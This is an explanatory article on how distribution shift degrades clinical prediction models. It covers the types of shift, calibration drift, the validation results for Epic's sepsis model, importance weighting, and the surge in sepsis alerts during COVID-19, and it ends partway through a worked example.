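# Distribution shift in clinical AI: how changes in patients, diseases, treatments and records break deployed models, and how to detect and correct the damage

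## What distribution shift is and how it harms a clinical model

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data the model receives in use. Researchers also call it dataset shift, or drift when it is gradual. In medicine it matters most for clinical prediction models. These formulas or computer programs use a patient's data (age, laboratory results, diagnosis codes, sometimes an image) to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. A doctor may use that probability to decide on a biopsy, or hospital software may turn it into an alert. The estimate is based on what happened to earlier patients. If new patients differ from them, or if staff treat or record them differently, a predicted risk of 20% may no longer mean that 20 in 100 such patients have or develop the disease, even though the program has not changed.

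### From past patients to a model in use

Developers train a model on the records of patients whose outcomes they already know. Each record holds inputs, written x, and an outcome, written y. For a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, x might be temperature, heart rate and white-cell count, and y might be whether the patient developed sepsis within a day. Training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set how much each input counts, until the predicted risks fit the recorded outcomes as closely as the method allows.

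The developers then validate the model, which means checking it on patients whose records were not used in training. Internal validation uses patients from the same population, such as a random fifth of the original records. External validation uses patients from a later period or another place.

Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical AI software when it counts as a medical device. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a "locked" algorithm as one that returns the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. The devices the agency had cleared by then typically used locked algorithms. Generative models, which produce text or images, fit this definition less well. They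 can give varying outputs to similar inputs, and they change whenever someone alters the underlying model or its prompts, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a legal summary of a newer FDA paper.

A locked model stays fixed after validation while the hospital around it changes. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that a good external result applies only to the patients, equipment and years studied, and does not guarantee the same performance elsewhere or later. They cite a model of in-hospital death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The spread of the results suggested that deaths at another hospital could range from about a quarter of the number the model predicted to nearly twice that number.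 For this reason, *Targeted validation*, a paper on the same problem, says that nobody should call a model "valid" without naming the population and setting they mean. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA wrote that many AI devices undergo mainly retrospective tests or static benchmarks, and that these methods cannot be expected to predict behaviour in a changing clinic.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

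Statisticians describe a population of patients by the joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome. Shift means that P(x, y) in use differs from P(x, y) in the training data. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is the distribution of inputs, P(y | x) is the risk for patients with given inputs, P(y) is the frequency of the outcome (its prevalence, for a disease), and P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs among patients who share an outcome. The usual types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

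Under **covariate shift**, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. A 75-year-old with given test results has the same risk as before, but the training data included few 75-year-olds, so the model's estimate for them may be little more than extrapolation.

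Under **label shift**, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. A disease becomes more or less common, but patients who have it present the same way as before. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for characterising shift, gives seasonal changes in incidence as an example.

**Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x), meaning that patients with the same inputs now have a different risk. A new treatment that alters the course of a disease causes concept shift, because patients admitted after its introduction no longer have the same odds of dying as earlier patients with identical admission results.

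The types of shift overlap. When pneumonia becomes rarer, a patient with a given cough and fever is less likely to have it, so label shift also changes P(y | x). This change follows a regular pattern that a simple correction can undo, as the prevalence example below shows, but concept shift in general has no such pattern. In *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021) link covariate and concept shift to problems where the inputs help cause the outcome, as in forecasting a complication. They link label shift to problems where the disease causes the inputs, as it causes the shadows on an X-ray. They also warn that researchers use the terms inconsistently.

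Butler and colleagues judge combined shifts, in which more than one type occurs at once, to be "more common than not in healthcare". *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) examines one such case, changes in when staff record information and what they record. For example, a hypothetical hospital used to order a lactate test only when a doctor suspected serious illness, but now orders one for every admission. The patients are the same, but far more records contain a lactate value, which is covariate shift. There is also concept shift, because the risk associated with having a lactate result has changed now that a result no longer means a doctor suspected serious illness.

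### What the performance measures pick up

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Its usual measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

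A model can rank patients well by risk and still predict risks that are too high or too low. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examine ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. In 894 women from 2015 to 2019, there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted, even though the AUROC was high, at 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. Yet the predicted risk of even a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below any sensible cut-off for major surgery. Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks to match observed frequencies without changing the rest of the model, can therefore correct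 the level of the risks, but in its usual form it cannot improve their order.

Most clinical decisions need a cut-off, the decision threshold, above which staff act. Three measures describe what happens there:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who really have the outcome.

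At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer (sensitivity 95%) and left 296 of the 460 with benign tumours unflagged (specificity 64%). Of its 578 flags, 414 were correct, a PPV of 72%. A clinician looking at an alert needs the PPV because nobody knows yet whether the patient has cancer.

Over time, a model's calibration tends to worsen before its discrimination does. The starkest example in Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 paper is EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. By the end, the model was predicting nearly three deaths for each one that occurred. Its discrimination, measured by AUROC, moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so a team that tracked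 only AUROC would have missed the problem. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in their review of 15 studies of change over time. Calibration worsened in all 11 studies that examined it, while discrimination worsened in only three of 12, and those three all drew on data from a single medical centre. The review included only studies that had tried to correct a shift, so its counts are a poor guide to how often models in general deteriorate, but they are better evidence of which measure worsens.

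### A fall in prevalence, worked through

A hypothetical model's alerts for a disease have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In the model's first year, 10% of patients have the disease. Later only 2% do, and nothing else changes.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
| Without the disease | 900 | 980 |
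| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |

Nearly half of the alerts nurses received used to identify a sick patient, but now only one in seven does. Correct alerts became much rarer because fewer patients were sick, while the number of false alerts hardly increased.

This is pure label shift, and Bayes' rule gives its effect on each patient's risk. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence, and

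new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

The prevalence odds have fallen from 10:90 to 2:98, so each patient's odds are now about 0.18 times their old value. If the model's risks were right in the first year, a patient it still puts at 50% now has a true risk of about 16%. Because the factor is the same for every patient, their ranking and the AUROC don't change. Multiplying the model's predicted odds by this factor corrects the risks. If the hospital then keeps its threshold at the same level of risk, it will get fewer alerts and a higher PPV, but it will miss some cases it would otherwise have caught.

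The example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a primer on these measures, recommends treating them as stable for practical purposes but acknowledges that features of the population can change them. A hospital where a disease has become rare may also be seeing milder cases, which are harder to detect, and sensitivity would then fall below 80% as well.

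### The Finlayson checklist

The arithmetic is the same whatever made the disease rarer. Hospitals can look for the cause with a widely used checklist from *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2021. The letter was written for clinicians and the committees that govern AI in hospitals, and it opens with the University of Michigan Hospital's shutdown of a sepsis alert in April 2020. It sorts the causes of shift into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour.

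| Group | What to ask about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | New devices that acquire data | More sensitive troponin tests change what a detectable level means |
| | New IT practices | A hospital moves from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes |
| | New software or infrastructure | A record-system update alters the definition of a variable |
| Population and setting | New demographics | An urban hospital acquires rural practices |
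| | A new practice setting | A model from an academic centre goes into community use |
| | New treatments or standards of care | Statins throw off models of cardiovascular risk |
| | Changed disease incidence | A chest X-ray model meets different rates and types of pneumonia |
| | Seasonality | A model leans too much or too little on influenza's seasonal trend |
| | New diseases and other unexpected events | Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu epidemic |
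| Behaviour | New incentives for clinicians | Payment rules raise the number of recorded sepsis diagnoses |
| | Changed patient behaviour | After a celebrity's diagnosis, people with few symptoms seek tests |
| | Changed clinical practice | New order sets change which tests patients get, and when |
| | Changed nomenclature | A new psychiatric manual creates autism spectrum disorder |
| | Behaviour that the AI system itself induces | Radiologists rely too heavily on mammography software |

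For each question, Finlayson and colleagues also suggest how to recognise the change and respond to it. For example, when a model moves to a new setting, the committee should consider a silent run, in which the model processes live patients without showing its output to clinicians. When a new treatment arrives, the committee monitors accuracy and calibration, clinicians report predicted risks that have begun to look consistently too high or too low, and developers retrain the model on patient data from after the change.

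The grouping is loose (a new drug comes under population and setting), and the letter describes the list as "not meant to be exhaustive". It gives no threshold for how large a change must be before someone acts. The list is most useful for working out which departments to contact: the laboratory, IT, billing and the sepsis committee.

### One statistical pattern, several causes

The checklist describes shifts in terms of clinical events, while the three types describe them in terms of probabilities, and no table converts one into the other. Butler and colleagues show why with a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently there, so they assume covariate shift and apply the standard remedy, importance weighting, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new hospital's. This barely helps, because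 the hospitals use different monitoring equipment and the same patient produces different numbers at each. Weighting assumes that a given reading carries the same risk in both places, which is false here. The right repair is to make the two hospitals' measurements comparable.

A change in prevalence is just as ambiguous. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson and colleagues, cites a study of US hospitals before and after Medicare, the federal insurance programme, introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups. Diagnoses of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and recorded mortality among these patients fell. The change in billing rules made it look as if a milder disease had surged, and a team that recalibrated its model to match would have fitted it to those rules. Telling a real change in disease from a change in recording requires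 knowledge of how the data were produced, which is the argument for causal methods.

Some shifts need no repair. Finlayson and colleagues count a mismatch as dataset shift only when it makes the system underperform, but the broader definition based on P(x, y) includes many harmless shifts. If the share of women among a hospital's patients rises from 48% to 55%, and the model's risks are right for both sexes, the input distribution has changed but every prediction is as good as before. If patients' risks change but stay on the same side of the decision threshold, decisions based only on that threshold stay the same. Butler and colleagues add that models may be naturally robust to some variations, and that a weak shift may need little adaptation.

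A fall in AUROC can overstate the damage to a model. Van Calster and colleagues recount that when researchers tested 104 cardiovascular models on outside data, the median AUROC dropped from 0.76 to 0.64. About a third of that drop occurred because the new patients were more alike, which makes them harder for any model to rank by risk. Missing the damage is more dangerous than overstating it. A pure concept shift doesn't change the distribution of inputs, P(x), so a hospital that checks only its inputs will find nothing wrong even though the risks it shows to doctors are out of date.

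## Changes in the patients and the place of care

A hospital's case mix is the make-up of its patients, including their ages, their illnesses, how sick they are and how they came to be there. It can change while the staff, software and treatments stay the same. As a town ages, its hospital gradually sees older patients with more long-term illnesses. Migration brings people whose disease rates differ from those of earlier residents and whose medical history may be in another country's records. A merger suddenly adds another hospital's patients. Referral patterns can change the mix even if the local population stays the same. When a hospital becomes the regional cancer centre, for example, nearby hospitals send it their hardest cases and keep the rest. Moving a model to a new site changes the entire case mix at once.

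*Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) uses "case-mix shift" as another name for covariate shift. In practice, changes in patients often alter P(y | x) too, and the remedy depends on which kind of shift has occurred.

### Too few similar patients in training

A change in P(x) alone can make a model less accurate, even though P(y | x), which the model estimates, stays the same. Elayan and colleagues point out that such a change is harmless only with unlimited training data and some overlap between old and new patients. With limited data, a model fits best where it had the most training patients, and it can be badly wrong about a small group, such as the very old, with hardly any effect on its average error. The problem is worse when a model built on adults is used on children, because its training data included no similar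 patients.

### Patients who look alike only on the record

Two patients can have identical inputs and different risks because something important went unrecorded. Call the missing fact u, for example frailty. The risk the model learns is an average over it:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, u) · P(u | x), summed over the values of u

Suppose that 70-year-olds with a certain set of test results have a 30% risk of dying if frail and 5% if not. At a community hospital 10% of them are frail, so their average risk is 7.5%. At a referral centre 40% are frail, so the average is 15%. A model trained at the community hospital without data on frailty would predict half the true number of deaths among these patients at the referral centre, even though age, test results and the effect of frailty are the same in both places. This is concept shift relative to the model's inputs, because patients with the same recorded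 data have a different average risk at each hospital. More records from the community hospital would make the 7.5% estimate more precise but would not correct it for the referral centre, which has to start recording frailty for the model to use or adjust the model to its own outcomes.

### Features that give away the hospital

A model can also identify which hospital a patient is in and base its predictions on that. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUROC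 of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on Indiana's.

Much of that 0.931 reflected which hospital an image came from rather than the state of the lungs. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any of them, scored 0.861. Within a single hospital, where that ranking cannot help, the same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of images from each.

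Zech and colleagues then built artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. Networks trained on lopsided cohorts did better than the network trained on the evenly split cohort when tested on new images from the same mixture, but not when tested on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks exploited the difference in prevalence. The size of the loss in Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the AUROC there could be anywhere between 0.745 and 0.885, and because the three sites labelled their images by different methods.

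Shortcuts remain a problem in newer imaging models. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray while preserving the patient's anatomy. Radiologists found the edited images realistic 93% of the time. Tests with these images showed that models trained to report many findings at once, including large general-purpose "foundation" models, used one disease as evidence for another. Adding edited images to the training data removed that shortcut. The experiment did not test whether the same method would stop a model from recognising which hospital an image came from. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (2026), a paper on monitoring, describes chest radiography as particularly sensitive to differences in site, image acquisition, prevalence and labelling.

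### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals run inside Epic Systems' record software, is the best-known example of a model performing worse at a new site. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUROC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). At an alert threshold of 6, on a scale of 0 to 100, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

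In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold and ignored the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. It could not have changed the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC is calculated across all thresholds.

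The figures of 0.76 or more and 0.63 measure different things, so the fall between them may not reflect distribution shift. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the difference in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news article from the university's health policy institute. Epic had counted cases billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two groups defined sepsis and its timing differently.

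Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much timing matters. Across 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they kept the model and the definition of sepsis fixed and changed only the cut-off that determined which scores counted.

| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
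| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sepsis test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model used antibiotics as an input, so it was partly detecting a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

The AUROCs in the table differ by up to 0.40, at least twice the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Differences in the definition and timing of sepsis could therefore account for the whole gap, though this doesn't prove that they did. To isolate the effect of the patients, someone would have to apply Epic's definition and timing to Michigan's records and compare the result with Epic's own. Until then, Michigan's AUROC of 0.63 is strong evidence that the model was of little use there, but weak evidence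 of distribution shift.

Other sepsis models are just as sensitive to the definition. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (2024) compared three interpretations of that definition on intensive-care records. The choice of onset time changed AUROC by up to 6%, whereas using the best modelling method improved it by 1% to 5%. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one set of predictions from the second version of Epic's model against three standard definitions and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94.

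### Why results differ between hospitals

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that published external AUROCs for the first version of Epic's sepsis model range from 0.47 to 0.83. The lower figure matches Kamran and colleagues' strictest test, so the range reflects differences in method as well as differences between hospitals. A single study covering several hospitals is a better guide to how performance varies between them.

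The first large study, *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023), covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022, when COVID-19 was also affecting how often the model raised alerts. According to IHPI's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggested that this was because sepsis is hard to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. They thought the model might be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases, although those hospitals also have less sepsis to detect.

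Label shift alone does not change AUROC, so a high sepsis rate here probably means that the patients are sicker and more alike. Dutta and colleagues saw the same gradient within one health system, where the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, lets each hospital tune the model on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned it this way. They used the same definition of sepsis throughout and looked for the score threshold that caught 60% of cases at each site.

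| Health system | Stays with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version outperformed the first at every site; the first had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The old pattern persisted after local tuning. Michigan and Oregon, the two sites made up only of specialist referral centres, had the most sepsis and the lowest AUROCs. Four sites are too few to separate the effect of sicker patients from that of other differences, such as how quickly a laboratory returns a blood count, which the model needs in the first hour. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably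 far fewer.

### Weighting old patients to resemble new ones

Where the trouble is too few similar patients, importance weighting can help. Elayan and colleagues' method starts from training data in which the change has already begun, with s older "source" patients and n recent "target" patients who stand in for those the model will meet. A logistic regression estimates from each patient's inputs the probability of belonging to either group. Each source patient then gets the weight

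w = min( [P(target | x) ÷ P(source | x)] × (s ÷ n), 1 )

and each target patient a weight of 1. The developers fit the prediction model by choosing the parameters that maximise

Σ wᵢ · [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

where pᵢ is the predicted risk of patient i and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if not. A patient with weight 0.1 counts a tenth as much as one with weight 1.

By Bayes' rule, the quantity inside the minimum is how common a patient's inputs are in the target group divided by how common they are in the source group. In an invented example with 90,000 source patients and 10,000 target patients, a source patient whose inputs suggest a 5% chance of belonging to the target group gets a weight of (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (90,000 ÷ 10,000), or 0.47. A 20% chance would give a weight of 2.25, which the cap reduces to 1. Without the cap, some patients would count as more than one person,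 which would overstate the model's certainty.

Elayan and colleagues tried this on 166,394 Swedish heart-attack patients, of whom 351 had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge. They created the shift by splitting the patients by age, and judged the models mainly by calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low.

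- With overlapping ages (source 18 to 80, target 57 to 103) and only 20,000 target patients, the weighted model had a slope of 0.98, better than training on everyone equally or on the target group alone.
- With the same overlap and 73,660 target patients, training on the target group alone was better, at 0.95 against 0.92.
- With no overlap (source over 75, target 75 or under), the weights of the source patients fell to almost zero. The weighted model was then no different from one trained on the target group alone. Both had a slope of 0.77 with a small target group and 0.94 with a large one.

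Weighting thus helped most when there were few new patients but some earlier patients resembled them. It did not improve discrimination in the overlapping scenarios, where the unweighted model trained on all patients had the highest AUROC. Elayan and colleagues recommend using the method routinely because they see no penalty, but the difference between 0.92 and 0.95 is a small penalty. The evidence is also thin. It comes from one registry and an artificial shift in age alone, and the tests used resampled patients from the same data instead of patients from a later year or another hospital. Weighting also cannot fix the frailty problem, which is a concept shift.

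### The local check before use

A hospital has to test a model on its own patients to know how well it will work for them. The simplest step is to compare the developer's patients with the hospital's own in a table of age, sex, long-term illnesses, route of admission and frequency of the outcome. A standardised difference (the gap between two means divided by the standard deviation) puts the rows on a common scale. In Zech and colleagues' data, the mean age was 63.2 at Mount Sinai and 46.9 at the NIH, with a standard deviation of about 16.5 in both, so the standardised difference was about one, which is very large. Even if the table shows only small differences, the two groups may still differ in ways that weren't recorded.

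The next step is a silent run, in which the model scores patients but clinicians don't see the scores. Dutta and colleagues did one at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the north-eastern US. They trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, it scored every adult in the hospital every 15 minutes. Hiding the scores matters because standard definitions of sepsis depend partly on whether a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. A visible alert can prompt a doctor to order both, and the alert then counts as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues, whose four sites had live alerts, acknowledge that this may have inflated their results.

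A silent run should also repeat Kamran and colleagues' test of whether the model recognizes sepsis before the doctors do. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for Sepsis-3, the definition used in training, held up when calculated only from scores before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when calculated only from scores before the first lactate order.

The AUROC of 0.89 covers all 198,494 encounters, 68% of which were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, so they are easy to rank below the sick, and including them raises the AUROC. Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a warning matters most, the AUROC was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.76). At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for this group, the model caught 69%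 of sepsis cases, but it flagged more than a third of the patients, and four in five flags were false.

Each subgroup result should be reported with its interval and number of cases. The smallest hospitals had 102 sepsis cases in total, and the model's AUROC there was 0.89, with an interval of 0.86 to 0.92, so it may perform slightly better or slightly worse there than at the other hospitals. An interval without the number of cases can mislead. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions, there was only one case of sepsis, yet the AUROC was 0.80 with an interval of 0.78 to 0.81, which looks precise. The same group also had one case under the CDC's surveillance definition, but the AUROC was 0.04.

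## New diseases and epidemics

A hospital's local check tests a model on the hospital's current patients. A new infection can make the results out of date within weeks, because it brings in patients with a disease that did not exist when the developers collected their training data.

### No category for the new disease

A diagnostic model usually has one output for each disease in its training data. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis by Composition*, call such a model closed-set. In a common design, the model computes a score z for each disease and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

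p(disease k) = exp(zₖ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over every disease in the model

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the model must divide all of the probability among the diseases it has outputs for. Suppose a model has outputs for influenza, bacterial pneumonia and heart failure. A patient with a new virus has a fever, a cough and low oxygen, and the model gives the three diseases scores of 2, 1 and −1. The softmax formula converts these scores into a 71% probability of influenza. That figure is meaningful only if the patient has one of the three diseases, and this patient has none of them.

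*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models that sorted symptom descriptions into six classes by giving them complaints from outside those classes, such as migraine. It scored the answers by entropy, which is 0 bits when one class gets all the probability and 2.58 bits when six classes share it equally. The models' ordinary output scores gave 1.0 to 2.1 bits, so they still favoured some classes over others. A method designed to express uncertainty reached about 2.5 bits. A clinician can take such a flat result as a sign that no listed disease fits well, though an unclear case of a familiar disease can look the same.

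A classifier may also assign many patients with vague symptoms to the same disease. A 24-disease classifier in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) apparently gave too much weight to fever, rash and body aches as signs of dengue. Only two-thirds of its dengue diagnoses were correct, the lowest share for any disease, although the test had just ten cases of each. If a disease that causes fever but isn't among the 24 began to spread, the classifier would probably label many of those patients as having dengue.

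Doctors also suspect familiar diseases first. *Case of Bundibugyo Virus Disease in Goma, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) describes a woman with this form of Ebola disease who was treated first for malaria and then for possible amoebic dysentery. When she got worse, a hospital tested her blood and found the virus. A closed-set model with no output for Bundibugyo could not have corrected the diagnosis.

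A sepsis model outputs a single score, which can trigger false alarms when a new virus spreads. In the model's training data, fever and a fast pulse often indicated a bacterial infection, so it gives the same high score to a patient whose signs come from the virus.

### Different patients, tests and beds

An epidemic also changes which other patients are in the hospital. In the spring of 2020, US hospitals cancelled planned surgery, which left far fewer fairly healthy patients on the wards just as very sick ones arrived.

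Testing also changes during an epidemic. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) studied 34,912 COVID-19 inpatients at Northwell Health, a hospital group in the New York area. They found that 68% of patients had no result for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and 44% had none for lactate. In *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability*, van Klaveren, Zanos and colleagues (2022) compared Northwell with four Dutch hospitals and suspected that doctors had measured some markers mainly in sicker patients, which would make the whole group look sicker than it was.

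The meaning of the outcome a model predicts can also change. Admission to intensive care, for example, depends on policy as well as illness. In the Dutch hospitals, the probability of admission fell with age after 70 because of a triage policy not to admit older patients. A model trained on those admissions could learn that an 80-year-old is in less danger than a 65-year-old with the same test results. To avoid this, van Klaveren and colleagues tested their intensive-care predictions only on Dutch patients under 70.

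### The shutdown at Michigan

When COVID-19 reached the University of Michigan's hospital, the hospital was using the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, with live alerts for scores of 6 or more. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, recalled in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that as COVID-19 admissions grew, nurses reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

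*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, which Singh co-wrote, calls the alerts spurious and attributes them to dataset shift, explaining that COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is plausible, but the letter doesn't support it with counts of correct and false alerts.

Singh and others then counted sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals in four US health systems, including Michigan's (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted each patient at most once a day, and lined up the hospitals' records by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

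| Start of week, relative to the week of the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Alerts per day rose by 43% between the first row and the row for 21 days after, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The nurses were therefore complaining about a real increase, which hospitals elsewhere also saw. The share of patients with alerts rose at most of the larger hospitals, while results at the smaller ones varied more.

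Cancelled surgery explains part of the rise in the share of patients triggering alerts, but none of the rise in the number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 patients missing from the wards would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from only 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The actual figure was 21%, so patients in hospital during the pandemic must have triggered alerts more often than the remaining patients from the earlier mix would have. They may have been sicker and more likely to have sepsis, in which case the extra alerts were appropriate, or the model may have flagged COVID-19 as sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not check which patients had sepsis, so their study cannot distinguish between these explanations. It is good evidence that the alert workload grew, but it does not show whether the model's accuracy changed.

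### How a virus can dilute the alerts

A hypothetical hospital shows how the second explanation would work. Of its 1,000 patients, 70 have sepsis. The model raises alerts for 180 patients, and 45 of the alerts are correct. A virus then arrives, and 150 patients with the virus replace 150 patients without sepsis. The model raises alerts for 90 of the patients with the virus.

| | Before the virus | During the epidemic |
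|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 70 |
| Correct alerts | 45 | 45 |
| False alerts, viral patients | 0 | 90 |
| False alerts, other patients | 135 | 113 |
| All alerts | 180 | 248 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 18% |

Before the virus, 135 of the 930 patients without sepsis (14.5%) triggered false alerts. Removing 150 typical patients from that group eliminates about 22 false alerts, and the viral patients add 90.

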